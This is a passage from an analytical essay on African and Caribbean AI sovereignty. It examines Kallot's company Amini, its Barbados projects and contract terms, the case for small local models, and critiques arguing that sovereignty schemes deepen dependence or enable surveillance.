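Technology companies prefer looser rules. TechCabal's *Microsoft says AI could add $136 billion to Africa* (2026) sets out Microsoft's case for letting data move freely. Customers or governments can hold the encryption keys, and sensitive personal data can stay in the country while anonymised data goes abroad for analysis and AI training. These measures would address many privacy concerns but not Kallot's complaint about payment, since harvest figures can be just as useful for training without the farmers' names.

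Onyeagoro makes the opposite mistake by arguing that data must stay on African infrastructure if AI is to work well for Africans. A medical model trained in Frankfurt on Kenyan records would learn the same things as one trained in Nairobi. The location of the servers affects cost, speed and control. The Kenyan start-up Qhala, for example, is building a language model for African languages on rented computers outside Africa. Its staff do their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and connections are faster. Kallot told the New York Times that without computing resources "you can't go anywhere", but Qhala is making progress, though slowly.

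### Small local models and large foreign ones

Kallot told the Geneva audience that the Global South would win by using its young technologists and supporting its communities, with smaller, more efficient models for local conditions. She does not want Africa to compete to build the largest model. In her view, countries should adopt foreign AI only where it serves them. In her article, she gave two examples of what to build: Amini's Earth Foundation Model, and Vulavula, a service from the South African company Lelapa AI that transcribes and analyses speech and text in South African languages.

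The same article argues that the "green AI" and "frugal AI" movements imply that developers in poorer countries cannot be trusted to make sustainable choices. It objects to the label and to outsiders who preach restraint, not to thrift. Kallot told Barfield that developers in emerging economies already know how to work within tight limits, and in Geneva she called constraints "our superpower".

Kallot's preference for small models is in tension with her complaint about data centres. A model that runs on a phone, or on the kind of low-power chip she worked on at Arm, needs little computing power once it has been trained. The better such models become, the less it matters that Africa has only 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. Ministries might still want local servers, but to control their own records rather than to gain computing power.

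How well small models do depends on the task. In AfroBench, Ojo and colleagues also compared general-purpose chatbots with much smaller models trained for a single task. A small specialised model can do better at tasks such as picking out the names of people and places in a sentence, if there are enough labelled examples to train it. That favours services like Vulavula. Large models have the advantage in answering open questions, which takes broad knowledge.

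Developers can also adapt an open foreign model, a middle course between building their own and renting a closed one. In *Lugha-Llama* (2025), Happy Buzaaba and colleagues took an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, and trained it further on text in African languages. The adapted model scored higher than other open models of similar size on IrokoBench. Adapting a model is cheaper than starting from nothing and keeps what the model has learned from English. It is also safer for sovereignty than renting a closed model, because the original developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy. But African developers would still depend on foreign companies to release newer models.

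This is close to Kallot's advice to use the Global North's models while moving beyond them. She cites as a precedent the Chinese company DeepSeek, which she says challenged OpenAI "by focusing on efficiency instead of large-scale computing". DeepSeek got strong results with less computing than its American rivals, but its resources were still enormous by African standards. It trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips. In 2025, Cassava, the company behind one of Africa's most advanced AI data centres, was planning to buy hundreds of Nvidia chips.

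DeepSeek's efficiency may also have come partly from large models that other companies paid to build. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. African developers could also use it where the licence permits, but they would then depend on others continuing to build the largest models.

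## What Amini's projects show about keeping value local

Kallot predicts that local ownership will keep income and skills at home. The fullest test of this so far is in Barbados, where Amini has supplied software and training. Kallot, ministers and officials have described the project in some detail but have given no figures for the money or jobs that have stayed on the island.

### The three-step method

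According to SDGCounting and Kickert, Kallot takes each government through the same three steps: digitising its records, making them useful for decisions, and keeping the skills and servers in the country. She opens by asking officials, "Do you even know how much data you have?"

For example, a ministry might have a cupboard of handwritten land deeds. Staff photograph each deed, software transcribes it, and someone checks the result and enters the owner, plot and date in a database. The ministry can then combine thousands of deeds with a flood map to find which houses in a parish are at risk and whom to warn. Local programmers maintain the system on a server in the country, so their wages stay there and the ministry can change the system without asking a foreign firm.

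Most of the benefit in this example comes from the first two steps. Families would get the same flood warning if the ministry rented a server in Virginia. Only the last step distinguishes Kallot's method from an ordinary digitisation contract. The case for that step depends on whether local wages, skills and control are worth the extra cost of local servers.

That cost is a problem for small countries, which may not have enough computing work to use a whole data centre. Kallot told Barfield that she would like emerging countries to build data centres together instead of sending data abroad or waiting for foreign firms to build them. In Geneva she proposed a wider framework for cooperation between countries that build, produce and apply AI, similar to the division of roles in her February 2025 article.

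Sharing a data centre would spread the cost of buildings, chips and engineers, but it conflicts with Amini's promise that a customer's data never leaves its borders. If Togo sent its records to a shared centre in Ghana, it would need guarantees protecting them from Ghanaian courts and officials. The engineering jobs would also be in Ghana, so Togo could end up supplying raw data for Ghana to process. Amini's cloud software offers a partial answer by routing each task according to sovereignty rules, data sensitivity and cost. Togo could keep medical files at home and send only rainfall records to Ghana. The two governments would still have to agree on how to divide the jobs and fees.

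### What Amini has delivered in Barbados

Kallot says she had fifteen minutes to pitch the project to Prime Minister Mia Mottley in a car racing to an event, and that Mottley answered, "Build it." Amini began with a way to read old documents. SDGCounting and Kickert report that Barbados's national records go back to the 1660s and include a large collection on the transatlantic slave trade, and that almost all of the national records exist only on paper.

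It is unclear how much of the archive work is Amini's. *Digitisation of archives continues* (Henry, 2022) describes the Archives Department as already digitising in February 2022, before Kallot decided to start the company. In June 2024 a fire destroyed one block of the archives and many valuable documents. The culture minister, Shantal Munro-Knight, said the loss would have been far greater without the technology used to recover records (NationNews, *Minister*, 2025). *Govt aims to open upgraded Archives site after fire* (Graham, 2025) reports that a purpose-built digitisation centre was due to open in early 2026. Neither 2025 article mentions Amini. Its contribution may be the software that reads the scanned pages.

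The records could earn money as well as inform officials. Munro-Knight said genealogy was among the archive's most popular services and attracted interest from abroad, and that there had been genealogy tours in Washington and Charleston.

Kallot has given conflicting accounts of the computing equipment Amini is supplying to Barbados. In July 2025 she told the Geneva audience that Amini was equipping the country with its "first microdata center", running on renewable energy. *Govt deepens digital sovereignty drive with AI partnership* (Brathwaite, 2026) quotes her as saying in January that Amini had been deploying its whole stack there, from small data centres to applications. But in the same speech she said Barbados would have its own computing resources once the plan was complete.

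Two months later, the Caribbean Broadcasting Corporation's *Barbados to establish first data centre in St. Andrew* (2026) reported that workers were still clearing the site of the country's "first data centre". Either Amini's unit was too small to count or it was not yet running. According to *Minister unveils $188m plan to build “world-class” digital economy by 2030* (Roberts, 2026), the new site will start with a 100-kilowatt system and grow to 15 megawatts. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the first system could run at most ten such servers, which would be enough to adapt and run small models.

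The government plans to own the first five megawatts and open the other ten to private investors, so foreigners could end up owning two-thirds of the centre. Neither article names Amini as the builder. NationNews' *Govt rolling out new services* attributes a plan for a 5.6-megawatt data centre to Kallot, which may be the government's share of the same project. She also proposed a private 6G network in time for Independence Day, 30 November, although the international standards for 6G are unfinished.

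The software is further along. ChatBB, an assistant for the public, answers questions about government services from official information. The ChatBB website offers it through WhatsApp, which the American company Meta owns, so even this part of the "sovereign" system depends on a foreign platform. According to Amini's *Bridge Terms of Service*, a second tool, BRIDGE, lets authorised officials query datasets that the government has supplied or approved. Kallot also said in January that Amini had been building models calibrated for local conditions, but Brathwaite's article includes no test results for them.

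On 12 January 2026, Amini and the technology ministry launched a 12-week course for ten young Barbadians who will help digitise the government's data systems. Kallot wants the course to build enough local skill for the work to continue. Ten people might maintain a small system, but twelve weeks is a short time to learn to run a data centre, adapt models and protect a ministry's files.

None of these accounts cites an independent evaluation of Amini's work. A useful one would compare the cost with that of a foreign cloud, count the local jobs and contracts, check whether Barbadian staff can fix a fault without help from Nairobi, and report what Amini earns. The technology ministry asked parliament for 187.8 million Barbadian dollars, about US$94 million, for 2026–27, but Roberts gives no figure for payments to Amini.

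### Projects in Africa and Nepal

There is much less evidence from Africa. Barfield gives no terms for the memorandum of understanding with Ivory Coast. He reports two uses that Amini advertises on its website: monitoring growing conditions to cut the cost of crop insurance, and warning Moroccan dairy producers about water sources at risk from climate change. These services may help farmers a great deal, but they support the case for better data rather than for sovereignty, because an insurer can buy a drought estimate even if no government owns a server.

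Kallot says Amini helps turmeric and ginger growers in Nepal build datasets about their own farms and profit from the data. She did not tell the Geneva audience how many farmers are involved or how much they earn.

The most developed example for Kallot's argument about Africa is therefore in the Caribbean. Barbados is a high-income country with fewer than 300,000 people, so its government can bring its ministries into one system far more easily than Nigeria's could. Success there would show that Amini's software works, but it would be weaker evidence that the model suits a large country with frequent power cuts.

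Barbados offers some evidence about Africa because it is an export market for Amini, a Nairobi company. Kallot predicted in October 2025 that within five to ten years African "intelligence" would be sold across the Global South. If Barbados's fees pay engineers in Nairobi, Kenya captures value from the project, but that money leaves Barbados.

### The forecast of $2.9 trillion

Kallot's only large figure for the economic benefit covers all of Africa. Ma reports her prediction that AI will add $2.9 trillion to the continent's economy over five years but names no study behind it, so the figure's source and exact meaning are unknown.

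Africa's annual output is roughly $3 trillion. If Kallot meant that AI would add a total of $2.9 trillion over the five years, it would have to add an average of $580 billion a year, about a fifth of current output. If she meant that annual output would be $2.9 trillion higher by the fifth year, AI would have to nearly double the economy. Microsoft's estimate of $136 billion, which TechCabal reported, is about a twentieth of Kallot's figure, though it may cover different countries or years.

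Even an accurate forecast of this kind would not support local ownership, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts everything produced in a country, including profits that foreign owners take home. An American firm's AI service could raise Kenya's GDP while much of the gain went to California. To support Kallot's case, a forecast would have to compare African incomes under local and foreign ownership.

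### One dataset from collection to sale

Contracts are a more direct check, because they determine who can profit from data. Amini (2025) publishes standard terms for businesses and individuals who use its platform. Kallot has not described the contract with the Nepalese spice farmers, which may differ from these terms. But suppose a cooperative of turmeric growers signs the standard terms and wants to sell a harvest forecast to a spice exporter.

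| Step | Who owns the data? | Who may copy it? | Who is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers record their plots and harvests | Depends on their agreement with the cooperative | Depends on the same agreement | The standard terms promise farmers nothing |
| The cooperative uploads the records | The cooperative | Amini and its licensors, mainly to provide the service | Amini |
| Amini's platform adds satellite images and maps | The cooperative keeps its records, Amini its platform, and other suppliers their images and maps | The cooperative, for its own internal business | Amini |
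| The cooperative sells its raw records | The cooperative | The exporter, as agreed | The cooperative |
| The cooperative sells the forecast | Unclear | The exporter, perhaps only with Amini's written consent | The cooperative, if the sale is allowed |

The terms give ownership to the "customer", meaning the account holder. If the exporter opened the account and had permission to upload the farmers' records, the exporter would be the customer. The farmers' rights would then depend entirely on what they had signed with the exporter.

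The last row is awkward for Kallot. Customers may use the platform to produce insights for "internal business use", but may not sell or adapt Amini's services without written permission. It is unclear whether a forecast made on the platform belongs to the customer or counts as part of the service. On a strict reading, the cooperative could sell its raw data but not forecasts made from it, which is the trade Kallot wants to end. Amini could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that gives customers the right to sell their results.

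Other suppliers' licences also limit what the cooperative can sell. The platform uses OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and anyone who publishes work derived from its data has to follow its sharing rules. So the cooperative might have to let others copy a map it had hoped to sell exclusively.

Leaving Amini could be difficult too. A customer can cancel at any time, but the main terms include no right to export the data in a usable format. Amini may also transfer the contract to another company without the customer's consent. If a large American firm bought Amini, the cooperative could end up with the kind of supplier it had tried to avoid.

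### Amini as a foreign supplier

Amini's own standard is that local teams should be able to operate, govern and extend the technology. The published terms for Barbados allow a partial test of whether Amini meets it.

Amini does well on governing. Its *ChatBB Terms of Service* (2026) is governed by Barbadian law, makes the technology ministry responsible for the service, and gives the government ownership of its content. Amini may use people's information only to provide the service on the ministry's instructions. The *Bridge Privacy Policy* (2026) likewise puts the ministry in control of information in BRIDGE and allows Amini to handle it only on documented government instructions.

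The results on operating and extending are weaker. Amini provides and maintains the ChatBB platform, and the software belongs to "Amini Corp and/or its licensors". Members of the public who want to exercise their data rights have to email Amini, even though their legal relationship is with the ministry. The terms of service do not disclose where the servers are or where Amini Corp is incorporated, so it is unclear whether American law applies.

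The ministry has a separate contract with Amini, which may give the ministry the source code or the right to hire another firm. The public terms mention that contract but don't describe its contents.

Kallot has given only general answers on these points. She told the Geneva audience that one of Amini's principles was open source, which means publishing software code for others to use and change, but she did not say which products it covered. ChatBB is proprietary. At the launch in Barbados, she said the country would control its own digital backbone but did not explain how Barbados could replace Amini. Other Caribbean governments face the same issue. TheDropTimes' *Bahamian Minister Sets Out Four Digital Sovereignty Priorities for the Caribbean* (2026) identifies control of encryption keys and the ability to move data and leave a supplier as matters of sovereignty in public contracts.

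Amini's finances make an exit plan more important. Of its roughly $6 million in disclosed funding, $4 million came in a 2023 round backed by two American investors, Salesforce Ventures and Female Founders Fund. These figures don't show how the shares are divided or who controls the company, but Amini probably cannot pay for large data centres itself. Construction often costs around $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips, so a 5.6-megawatt centre could cost about nine times its disclosed funding, and the government or outside investors would have to provide the money.

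Barbados uses local technology firms as well as foreign ones. The Touchstar Group, a Barbadian start-up, built Pearly, a government app that shows live bus locations, according to Barbados Today's *Government goes digital with Pearly* (2026). If Amini's trainees founded or joined such firms, the island would keep more of the later contracts.

### Whether sovereignty projects deepen dependence

Bulelani Jili, who teaches at Georgetown University, doubts that training will change much by itself. Drawing on research in Kenya, Jili (2026) argues in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that projects meant to strengthen national control can deepen dependence, because they still rely on foreign equipment, money and expertise. His main example is training in AI, cybersecurity and data science. Such programmes bring global technology companies into public institutions, fit courses to foreign demand and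 prepare Kenyans for the less valuable jobs in the industry. Governments then treat a shortage of skills as the problem, while foreign companies continue to own the platforms.

In his article, Jili claims only that this pattern occurs in some cases, and he does not measure Kenya's dependence before and after a project. The Barbados course also differs from his example because the trainees are to work on their own government's systems. Kallot wants countries to own servers and models as well, which partly answers his complaint. But Amini owns the ChatBB software, which fits his argument well.

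Kallot could reply that depending on Amini is safer than depending on Amazon. Barbados is a tiny customer for Amazon but an important one for a company as small as Amini, so Barbados should be able to bargain harder with Amini. But Amini is much more likely than Amazon to go out of business.

African Business' *Building AI on African terms* makes a related objection to laws that require local storage. Data becomes valuable when people organise and analyse it with software and computing power, so storing it locally achieves little if foreign companies control everything else. These laws have even created business for foreign suppliers such as Huawei. Broad restrictions can also cut local developers off from foreign data and research partners.

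This objection is strong against relying on storage alone, but Kallot's method also includes local analysis and skills. The article presents a more serious challenge to her, with evidence that African start-ups are already building legal, health and education services cheaply on top of ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They can earn money without owning a data centre, though they still depend on foreign suppliers.

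The article accepts that local storage can protect sensitive government, health, security and electoral data, and that it sometimes attracts investment in data centres. Soulé also recommends keeping electoral data in the country. A government with little money could start by storing those records locally and rent foreign computing for the rest.

### Control by governments or by citizens

A government that gains control over data may use it against its own people. Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in everyday operations. Soulé's brief lists censorship and surveillance among the possible motives for requiring local storage, although data protection and economic development are more common reasons in Africa.

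In *Data was never free*, Soy acknowledges that some states have used digital sovereignty as an excuse for internet shutdowns and spying on opponents. She replies that the principle is still sound, and that the test is whether citizens benefit from government control of data and have rights under it. She notes that the African Union's data policy warns against crude storage rules and calls for independent regulators with real powers to investigate. She also cites a Kenyan High Court case in which judges suspended Worldcoin's collection of iris scans and ordered the deletion of biometric data. But the defendant was a foreign company, so the case is weaker evidence that courts will restrain their own governments.

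Amini's system for linking ministries' data raises the same issue. It could spare a widow from proving her husband's death to four offices, but it could also let the police look through her medical records. Amini advertises permissions and audit trails for the AI agents that work across departments, but these protect citizens only if someone outside the government can inspect them.

ChatBB's terms let users keep ownership of their messages but allow the ministry to use them to provide services, improve ChatBB and maintain records. The terms refer to users' rights over their information but don't list them. For someone who has told ChatBB about an illness or a debt, owning the message is less useful than being able to have it deleted and to complain to an independent regulator if the ministry refuses.
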